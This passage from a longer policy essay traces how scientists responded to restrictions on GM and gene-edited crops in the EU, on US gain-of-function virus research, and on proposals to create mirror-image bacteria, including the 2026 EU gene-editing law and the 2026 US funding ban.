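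In 2015 the EU also let member states opt out of growing an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen of the 28 states, and four regions in two others, used a transitional procedure to exclude their territory from approvals. The Commission passed each request to the company, which could object. Italy used the procedure to ban MON 810, and an Italian farmer who had planted it anyway challenged the ban. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the procedure and the ban were lawful (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026).

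The restriction was much weaker where European farmers needed GM products. Livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of which is GM, and meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it need no label. Spanish farmers could sell MON 810 as feed for the same reason. Campaigners wanted to keep GM out of feed too, and some retailers tried, but no government would cut off the supply.

### How plant scientists responded

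In the late 1990s, teams of volunteer campaigners pulled up trial crops by hand, often after announcing the raid in advance, and police usually made no arrests, according to The Western Producer's *Biotech debate grows in Europe*. The Confédération Paysanne, a left-wing French farmers' union, destroyed a Monsanto plot.

Public researchers suffered as well as companies. At Colmar, in Alsace, the French agricultural institute INRA planned a trial of virus-resistant vines with a local committee that included environmentalists. Activists uprooted the vines in August 2010. Involving critics did not protect the trial, because the people who destroyed it did not feel bound by the committee's agreement.

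In 2012 Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in England, was testing wheat that gave off a scent aphids release when in danger, hoping it would drive aphids away. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would remove the wheat on 27 May. The scientists replied with an open letter and a video asking the protesters to talk to them and leave the plants alone. Thousands of people signed a petition supporting the scientists. One man broke in a week early and did minor damage, but on 27 May police kept a few hundred protesters away from the field.

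The trial survived, and in 2015 the scientists reported that the wheat had failed to repel aphids in the field. The research had cost about £730,000 and the security more than £2 million. Rothamsted's scientists had been conciliatory in public, which won them a good deal of sympathy. But a university department that couldn't afford the fences and guards would have had good reason not to attempt such a trial.

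Other scientists were much angrier. In June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter calling on Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A. They asked how many poor people had to die before the campaign counted as a "crime against humanity", a phrase close to the one Darwin had used against opponents of physiology in 1881. Greenpeace answered that nobody was blocking the rice and that it was still not ready after some twenty years of research. Few of the signatories worked on crops, and the letter had no visible effect on European law.

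Scientists were still angry 15 years after the 2001 law, although the experiments on reactance suggest their anger should have faded once the rules were in force. The approval process may have kept them angry, because every new application reopened the dispute.

Gene editing then gave scientists a stronger case. It can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding a gene from another species, and the result may be identical to a natural mutation. The Confédération Paysanne and other groups argued in the French courts that such plants were GM organisms. In July 2018 the Court of Justice agreed. Its ruling exempted older crops that breeders had made by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, which causes many random mutations. Scientists thought it absurd to regulate the more precise method more strictly.

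Within months, researchers from more than 75 European institutes had signed a joint statement against the ruling, and the Commission's own chief scientific advisers had urged it to revise the law. Students started a petition for a change, but it fell far short of the million signatures it needed. In January 2024, more than thirty Nobel laureates and over a thousand other scientists urged the European Parliament to accept looser rules. This was a full counter-mobilisation, but unlike the molecular biologists who lobbied in the 1970s, these scientists were trying to undo a restriction that had been in place for most of their careers.

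### The law on new genomic techniques

The member states asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and the Commission proposed a law in July 2023. Parliament approved its negotiating position in February 2024 by 307 votes to 263, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Crop gene editing greenlighted by European Parliament* (2024) reports. Parliament wanted labels on the new plants and a ban on patenting them. In December 2025, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text that dropped the patent ban and required labels only on seed.

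Parliament passed the law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, according to FoodIngredientsFirst. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission has to write detailed rules before then, and the old rules cover gene-edited plants in the meantime.

The law covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which alters a plant's own DNA at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants that the modified plant could cross with. Category 1 is for plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. The law limits the number of these changes, to 40 for soya, 80 for maize and 120 for wheat according to *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026). Other plants made by these methods fall into category 2 and are subject to an adapted version of the GM rules, while transgenic crops stay under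 the old GM rules.

| Rule | Transgenic crops | Category 1 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and authorisation before sale | Yes | No, only a check that the plant qualifies |
| Label on food | Yes | No, only on seed |
| Company must supply a detection method | Yes | No |
| Member states can ban cultivation | Yes | No |
| Organic farmers may use them | No | No |

The campaigners' opponents wrote most of this law. The test for category 1 is whether conventional breeding could have produced the same plant, which is essentially the argument scientists had made since 2018. Jessica Polfjärd, the Swedish conservative who negotiated for Parliament, firmly supported looser rules. Farm organisations also wanted the law. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, calling it a "landmark decision". Rothamsted,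 which by then had gene-edited crops of its own, welcomed the law too.

Critics of GM crops still won some concessions. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable* reports that, at Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1. Those were the two main traits of the crops campaigners fought in the 1990s. Organic farmers kept their ban. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic* (2026) reports that companies cannot patent traits that occur in nature and that farmers kept the right to save seed. Companies must disclose other patents and declare whether they will license them on fair terms, and the Commission must study the effects of these patents (Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*).

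Scientists did not get everything they wanted either. *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, lists the excluded traits and the ban on use in organic farming among the law's limitations, along with the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

### Did the scientists' hostility cost the campaigners the new law?

The campaigners regard the law as a heavy defeat. European Coordination Via Campesina (2026), which represents small farmers, credits the strict rules of the early 2000s to "a large mobilization of farmers and citizens" and accuses Parliament of giving up those rules to benefit seed companies. Its complaint is largely about who controls food, which evidence that a plant is safe to eat does not address. It is also harder for farmers to avoid gene-edited crops if no company has to supply a way of detecting them.

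Yet the vote among governments was close. According to records of the Council of the European Union, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the law in April 2026, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. An abstention counts against the law, and these nine states have about a third of the EU's population, just under the share of slightly more than 35 per cent needed to block it. In 1999 a smaller group of governments had been enough to stop GM approvals.

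If campaigners had lost because scientists disliked them, one would expect some governments or voters to have changed sides on scientists' advice. Scientists did give politicians a respectable reason to treat gene editing differently, and some politicians clearly used it. The right-wing Patriots group told Parliament that it still opposed GM organisms but that the new plants were "entirely different". Even supporters of the new law did not want to defend GM crops, which suggests that the old campaign had kept much of its influence. Scientists would have wanted looser rules for gene editing even if they had been on excellent terms with Greenpeace.

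Elections probably mattered more. Meunier points out that the Parliament of 2026 was different from the one that had asked for labels and risk assessment in 2024. In June 2026 members tried to restore some of those demands, but each amendment needed an absolute majority of the 720 seats. One lost by 269 votes to 357, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*. Two thirds of the Social Democrats who voted supported it, compared with only 9 of 169 members of the conservative European People's Party. D&T's *NGOs Call on Gov't to Keep Agriculture GMO-Free* (2026) reports that members from Hungary's Tisza party surprised local campaigners by voting for the law, after more than 20 years of political consensus in the country against GM farming.

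Shoppers had also become less of a threat. In a 2019 EU survey, only about a fifth of people had heard of genome editing, while three fifths had heard of GM ingredients. Some food companies still sided with the campaigners. TVC News reports that 376 of them, including the German supermarket group REWE, signed a letter in 2024 calling for labels. But this was a milder step than supermarkets took in the 1990s, when they removed GM products from their shelves.

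Not every scientist had turned against the campaigners. In a study described in Testbiotech's *New study finds ecological effects of NGT plants are unpredictable*, two scientists call for rigorous environmental assessment of gene-edited plants. One of them had sat on the GM panel of the EU's food safety authority.

The older restriction is much better evidence against the alienation argument. Scientists opposed it for a quarter of a century, with Nobel laureates and a trade ruling on their side, and could not remove it. Even GMWatch, in its gloomy *Review 606* of October 2026, notes that the industry has not been able to roll back the rules on existing GM crops. Governments and supermarkets did not need scientists' help to reject these crops.

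Scientists' opposition may have mattered little for part of that time, though. The groups now suing over the new law say that Europe grew almost no GM crops "due to opposition from consumers and the market" (GMWatch, *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*). If they are right, farmers would have had few buyers even if scientists had won every argument about the rules. Campaigners had created much of that opposition, so it still counts as their influence. But a cause with less public support could not expect its restrictions to last as long.

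The campaigners' 2018 court victory will have kept many gene-edited plants under the EU's old GM rules for ten years, even though the campaigners lost the vote in 2026. If the court had ruled the other way, companies could have sold these plants in Europe without GM approval from 2018. But like the prosecution of David Ferrier, the case united scientists against the campaigners, and it led directly to the reform. A more modest demand, such as labels without full risk assessments, might have won enough support to last. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and a group of German organic breeders have asked the EU's courts to annul the law, which may give the campaigners more time.

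## Research that makes viruses more dangerous: pauses in a divided field

Scientists who study infectious disease have argued among themselves since about 2012 over whether anyone should make dangerous viruses more dangerous to learn how pandemics begin, whereas most plant scientists were on the same side in the dispute over GM crops. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused some of this work. In 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider range of it for three years, and in July 2026 it announced a ban on funding the experiments it considers most dangerous.

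Research that makes viruses more dangerous is usually called gain-of-function research, but that term covers far more. A U.S. Government (2014) Q&A defined gain of function as any modification that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity", which includes altering bacteria to make human insulin. The controversial experiments are those that could help a germ spread between people, cause worse disease or evade immunity, and so might start a pandemic after an accident or deliberate misuse. Supporters hope the results will help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics doubt that the knowledge is worth the risk.

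### The flu researchers' pause

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, considered two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board first wanted the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it instead recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

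In January 2012, during the argument, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. They would do nothing that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and would stop experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets, according to a news release reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

The flu researchers still defended their research as safe and important, and cited the "intense public debate" as their reason for stopping. They seem mostly to have wanted to calm other people's fears, whereas Paul Berg and his colleagues had called for a pause in 1974 because they themselves feared an accident.

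The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka pointed out in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that Dutch government advisers had found the existing containment adequate, while Canada's public health agency had decided on the highest level. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, writing in a letter that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The letter is quoted in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

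By then the NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of new funding rules at a workshop, and it issued the final version in February 2013. Officials above the funding agency now had to review any proposed work likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Proposals had to meet seven conditions, including that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein considers the first of these the most important, because there is little point in preparing for a virus that would never exist unless a scientist made it.

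### Two groups of scientists in 2014

Some virologists had objected to the flu experiments from early on. Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* describes a letter by Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who argued that the work did not help anyone develop vaccines or drugs. This put him at odds with the European Society for Virology, although the society said it opposed only the use of export law to control the research. Wain-Hobson said he and the other signatories were "not against the science".

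A series of accidents at American government laboratories widened the argument in 2014. Staff sent out live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1. None of the accidents involved attempts to enhance a virus, but they happened at some of the best laboratories in the country.

On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), an international group of scientists, warned that incidents with regulated pathogens happened more than twice a week on average in American laboratories. It wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer methods. Three Nobel laureates signed the statement, and the group cited Asilomar as its model, according to BioEdge's *Top scientists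 call for restrictions on pathogen creation*.

A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon formed. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports 36 initial signatories. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group called the research essential and was confident that scientists could do it safely. It also argued that the risks and benefits were hard to compare accurately because results were often unexpected and built up over time.

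This last argument can support either side. If nobody can estimate the benefits of an experiment, a cautious person will say nobody has justified the risk. The two groups disagreed more about who should have to prove their case than about the facts.

The Cambridge Working Group had standing that most campaigners in earlier disputes lacked. At Asilomar, the organisers never put the open letter from Science for the People up for discussion. Within about three months, the Cambridge scientists had a federal funding pause and the promise of a risk assessment. The accidents were the immediate cause of the pause, but officials would have found it hard to dismiss Nobel laureates as people who did not understand biology.

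Some advocates of tighter rules were scientists themselves, but that did not make them the researchers' allies. Marc Lipsitch, one of the most persistent advocates, was a Harvard epidemiologist who studied how diseases spread. Nobody was asking him to give up his own experiments, so Kawaoka had no more reason to welcome a restriction from him than from a politician.

### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would stop funding certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many researchers. The government also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, and many were unsure whether they could continue. Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news".

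| | Researchers' pause | Funding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 39 flu researchers | US government |
| Planned length | 60 days | About a year |
| Actual length | A year, to January 2013 | Three years and two months, to December 2017 |
| Scope | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals; live experiments with strains that already spread between ferrets | Federally funded work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals |
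| Exemptions | None announced | Tests on natural viruses, unless likely to strengthen them; work urgently needed for public health or national security |
| Replacement | Health department review of some H5N1 proposals, later extended to H7N9 bird flu | Health department review of work with any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" |

Exemptions narrowed the pause considerably. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that it had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. He described the other 11 as "probably obsolete" by the end of the pause. Epstein records that two frozen projects came back for review in 2018. For most of the rest, the pause may have become permanent, although some researchers may have returned with different proposals. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium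 on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Collins did not consider the new policy a significant shift, since the NIH had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium.

Researchers disliked the uncertainty at least as much as the restriction. When the pause ended, Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that scientists had spent time justifying it. But he also told CIDRAP, for its article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that he was "really pleased" they now had some clarity. Kawaoka planned to propose experiments he had been unable to do. These comments sound relieved, and they are much milder than the letters molecular biologists wrote to Congress in 1977.

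### The 2017 framework

During the pause, the government paid a contractor for a thousand-page assessment of risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two symposia. So the Cambridge group got the inquiry it wanted, despite the objection that no such inquiry could be accurate. In May 2016, the biosecurity board recommended extra review for any study likely to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

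The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, adopted a framework based on this advice in December 2017. The framework set out eight criteria for reviewing a proposal and required a review outside the agency that would fund it. But it exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development, while the board had said only that such work would not usually need review.

Biosafety advocates were lukewarm. Lipsitch told CIDRAP that the framework was "a small step forward", but doubted that one of its main tests would stop anything. The test required researchers to show that no safer method could answer the same question. If the question is whether one particular strain found in nature can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can settle it for certain, so the proposal will always pass. Lipsitch thought that question was not very useful anyway,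 because every strain is different. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, considered the exemption for surveillance a potentially serious weakness and would have liked to see the system working before the pause ended.

The department reviewed four proposals in seven years, fewer than even the framework's designers had expected. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and rejected the last in 2024.

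Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues. Of the 361 who answered the relevant question, 63 (about 17 per cent) said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same place. They may also have misunderstood the official definition, which was confusing. If not, most of this research was escaping review. Epstein finds neither possibility reassuring. The survey did not measure how virologists felt towards their critics.

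### How COVID-19 hardened both sides

The pandemic began in Wuhan, where a research institute had altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. The NIH had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the project, though it required the institute to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. The agency maintains that the project's viruses were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. Many virologists think the pandemic virus reached people from an animal at a market. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence either way.

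The vagueness of the phrase "gain of function" made matters worse. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul shouted at Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease official, that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci shouted back that it had not. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required special review, and the NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not require it.

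Before the pandemic, virologists had been defending themselves against the charge that they might cause a disaster, but by 2023 many people believed they had already caused one. In January of that year, 156 virologists replied in *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023). They blamed a "small but vocal group" for mixing up legitimate questions about safety with uncertainty about where the virus came from. They feared that hearings in Congress would strengthen "an anti-science, fear-based movement", and criticised a newspaper article for dwelling on laboratory accidents when most pandemics start with animals.

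They agreed that some experiments are too risky and that there should be a way to prevent them. But they thought Congress should leave such decisions to experts, with appropriate oversight, as molecular biologists had argued in 1977. They also said the rare worrying experiments were already "subject to stringent oversight". By then the health department had reviewed three proposals in five years.

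The commentary lumped the critics together in roughly the way the alienation argument predicts. Lipsitch had been calling for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, long before COVID-19, but a reader of the virologists' article could easily have taken him for part of a backlash against science. But at least some of the angry virologists were still willing to talk. Two of the signatories, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, helped run a workshop that brought together scientists with differing views. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's findings, including that the disputed experiments are a very small fraction of biological research.

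Biosafety advocates made their case mainly to the government. In 2023 officials asked for comments on revising the rules, including how much the changes would burden scientists. In its reply that October, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) objected to the emphasis on burden because it could make protecting people, animals and the environment seem less important than researchers' convenience. The centre still wanted rules that would not hold back science unnecessarily, and on that point it was fairly close to the 156 virologists.

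### The compromise of 2024

The biosecurity board had meanwhile advised the government to widen the review. It wanted to include moderately virulent pathogens, because COVID-19 had overwhelmed hospitals despite killing only a small proportion of those it infected. It also wanted to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that an early draft made "some important advances" but left much unaddressed.

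The White House published its new policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It accepted most of the broader scope and removed the exemptions. Scientists gained something too, since the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many of them, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Officials dropped the requirement that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein finds difficult to explain.

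Both camps were fairly satisfied. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). His main complaint was that the government would not tell the public enough about the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful research, was also largely positive, though she thought much would depend on how officials interpreted the rules.

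This is a problem for the alienation argument. Virologists were probably angrier with their critics in January 2023 than ever before, and sixteen months later the critics got much of what they wanted. The White House had heard from both sides and could act whether or not virologists liked the critics. Congress had also passed a law in December 2022 requiring the White House to review the policy.

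### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2025, the week the compromise rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the policy. The Harvard Chan School reports that several experts thought the order's wording was vague enough to include low-risk studies with large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

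The NIH issued notices in May and June to carry it out. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists protested that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

The people who most wanted a crackdown were soon unhappy too. By September the deadlines in the order had passed without a new policy, and the NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University and a critic of the research, had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go in August. He told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

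The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that does any of seven things to a biological agent, such as making it more harmful or transmissible, if the result could seriously damage society. Research classed as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research can receive money only after an independent body reviews it and finds that the ban does not apply. Researchers must assess their own work continuously. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

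The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign partners, and it does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. An interagency group will consider how to cover privately funded research, which would probably require a new law.

As of late 2026, much depends on how officials apply these definitions. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. Universities have until January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

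Scientists who had disagreed for years now shared some complaints. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall believed the policy's purpose was to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supported strong oversight but warned that the ban's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

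In August 2026 the NIH (2026) also proposed replacing its ordinary safety rules, which grew out of Asilomar, with a policy covering all biological hazards, and promised less red tape for low-risk work. It had first held listening sessions around the country with researchers, biosafety staff and the public.

### Did the virologists' resistance matter?

Virologists' resistance probably set biosafety advocates back somewhat before the pandemic. Scientists for Science could not prevent the funding pause or the risk assessment, but the framework that followed had large exemptions and led to very few reviews. It is hard to say how much the virologists contributed to this, because NIH officials, not the researchers, decided which projects to send for review, and an agency that funds virology has its own reasons not to obstruct it. There is also little sign that the advocates would have done better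 by asking for less, since the researchers' voluntary pause in 2012 produced an even narrower rule.

After 2020, politics mattered more than relations between the two groups. Suspicion about Wuhan gave the advocates' cause far more political support than their arguments had, but it also gave the decision to people who did not especially need their advice. The White House set aside a policy that Lipsitch had graded A minus, and took more than a year to produce one whose effects he could not predict. The advocates' side succeeded in getting research restricted, but the advocates had more influence over which research was restricted, and how, in 2024, when they still had to bargain with virologists.

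The virologists' resistance to stricter oversight may have hurt them more than it hurt their critics. If the 2017 framework had covered more research, including the work in Wuhan, the NIH could at least have shown senators that independent reviewers had examined it. Stricter rules might not have satisfied people who believed scientists had caused the pandemic. But the scientists ended up with a ban after defending the existing oversight as stringent, even though it reviewed almost no research.

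## Mirror life: researchers who called for a halt to their own work

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Several of them had hoped to create it themselves. Some of their colleagues think they exaggerate the danger, but nobody has campaigned against them the way molecular biologists and virologists campaigned against earlier restrictions.

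### What a mirror organism would be

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left hand and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, and the World Health Organization describes them as "not a focus of concern" in its guide *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

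A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026, as Nield (2026) notes in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems detect germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed shapes might not fit. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, illustrates the mismatch in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* by saying that her left glove won't fit her right hand. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary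 bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In the worst case the scientists considered, it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species. They admitted that their analysis was uncertain and that the only conclusive test would be to build a mirror bacterium.

### How the field changed its mind

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. They settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). That year the NSF made two grants for work on mirror cells, together worth nearly $4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025).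 Adamala, who received some of the money, told The New York Times (2024) that making a mirror cell would have meant making "a second tree of life".

Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the danger in 1992, but mirror cells seemed so remote that hardly anyone followed up on the warning. The 2019 meeting included no immunologists or specialists in infectious disease. Glass thinks that chemists also had not noticed how far biologists had got with building cells from scratch, and that biologists had not noticed how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

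The fear that changed the researchers' minds began at Open Philanthropy, a charity that also funds AI safety, when someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the charity began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity risks including this one. In February 2022, Esvelt explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none. He asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew, and they couldn't reassure him.

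Relman then worked with the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and a growing group that included Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He later realized that the body might fail at the earlier steps of detecting an infection. Glass thought the idea couldn't be real until Relman and an Open Philanthropy staff member visited him and went through the arguments. He told Ornes that he started to feel ill because his work of the past 20 years might be helping to bring about a catastrophe.

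Before publishing anything, members of the group briefed the White House, the NSF, the NIH, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments. They also reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were trying not to "blindside anybody".

An outside funder raised the question and supplied some of the money, but it approached leading scientists in private, gave them two years to look for errors, and left the announcement to them. This was roughly the patient explanation that Steven Byrnes recommended for AI researchers. K. Eric Drexler did the opposite with nanotechnology when he took his case to the public before he had won over the chemists.

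### What the signatories wanted to stop

The warning appeared with a 299-page technical report. The warning's signatories worked in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024). Besides Esvelt, Relman, Szostak, Hand and Glass, they included Craig Venter and the Harvard geneticist George Church. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life.

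In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They had come to think that nobody should create a mirror organism, even one designed to die outside the laboratory, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They recommended that research with this goal "not be permitted" and that funders publicly refuse to support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of the mirror genes or mirror proteins a cell would need, and suggested that governments consider new laws and some monitoring of supplies.

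The signatories wanted no new restrictions on related research into mirror molecules for medicine or basic science, and they wanted most work on building ordinary cells to continue. Mirror bacteria might be useful for producing mirror molecules, but the signatories saw little to lose by giving them up because chemists could make the molecules in other ways.

### Two years of meetings

The group has since worked mainly through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose backers include Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Eleven of the signatories advise the fund. In 2025 scientists discussed mirror life at Asilomar, 50 years after the recombinant DNA conference there, and then in Paris and Manchester. That September the US National Academies held a workshop in Washington at the fund's request, according to the National Academies'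 *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

These meetings have mostly produced advice. At Asilomar, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In its February 2026 guide, the WHO agreed that mirror life could do catastrophic harm and offers few benefits, but it only referred governments to existing, non-binding guidance. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

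Some funders have made firmer commitments. The Sloan Foundation has said it will not finance research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors on science, published a similar refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In *Danger in the mirror*, the science writer Tom Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium as of February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed. Fady accepted that some limits would be hard to draw, but thought that not doing research aimed directly at mirror life was "a simple ask".

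The work seems to have stopped even without a binding rule. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. It's hard to say how much this has delayed mirror life, because nobody had been close to creating it. Estimates of how long it might take to become possible range from 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues thought $500 million to $1 billion might bring it sooner, which is at least 125 times what the NSF had spent on its two grants.

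### The objections and the replies

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, makes mirror molecules and did not sign the warning. Writing in Nature, Zhu (2025) agreed that prohibiting dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial", but thought hard limits on basic research were premature. His group took nearly four years to make one fragment of a mirror protein. A mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which scientists have yet to characterise. He compared limits at this stage to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

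Zhu proposed that governments wait to write rules until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Nobody has done this yet, and a mirror cell would be much harder, so governments would still have time to act. Cuéllar and colleagues argue for acting now, because international agreement is slow and early action has little downside. Interests may also change while governments wait. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are completely safe and that it will keep them contained. Such a company would presumably lobby against any rule that threatened its product.

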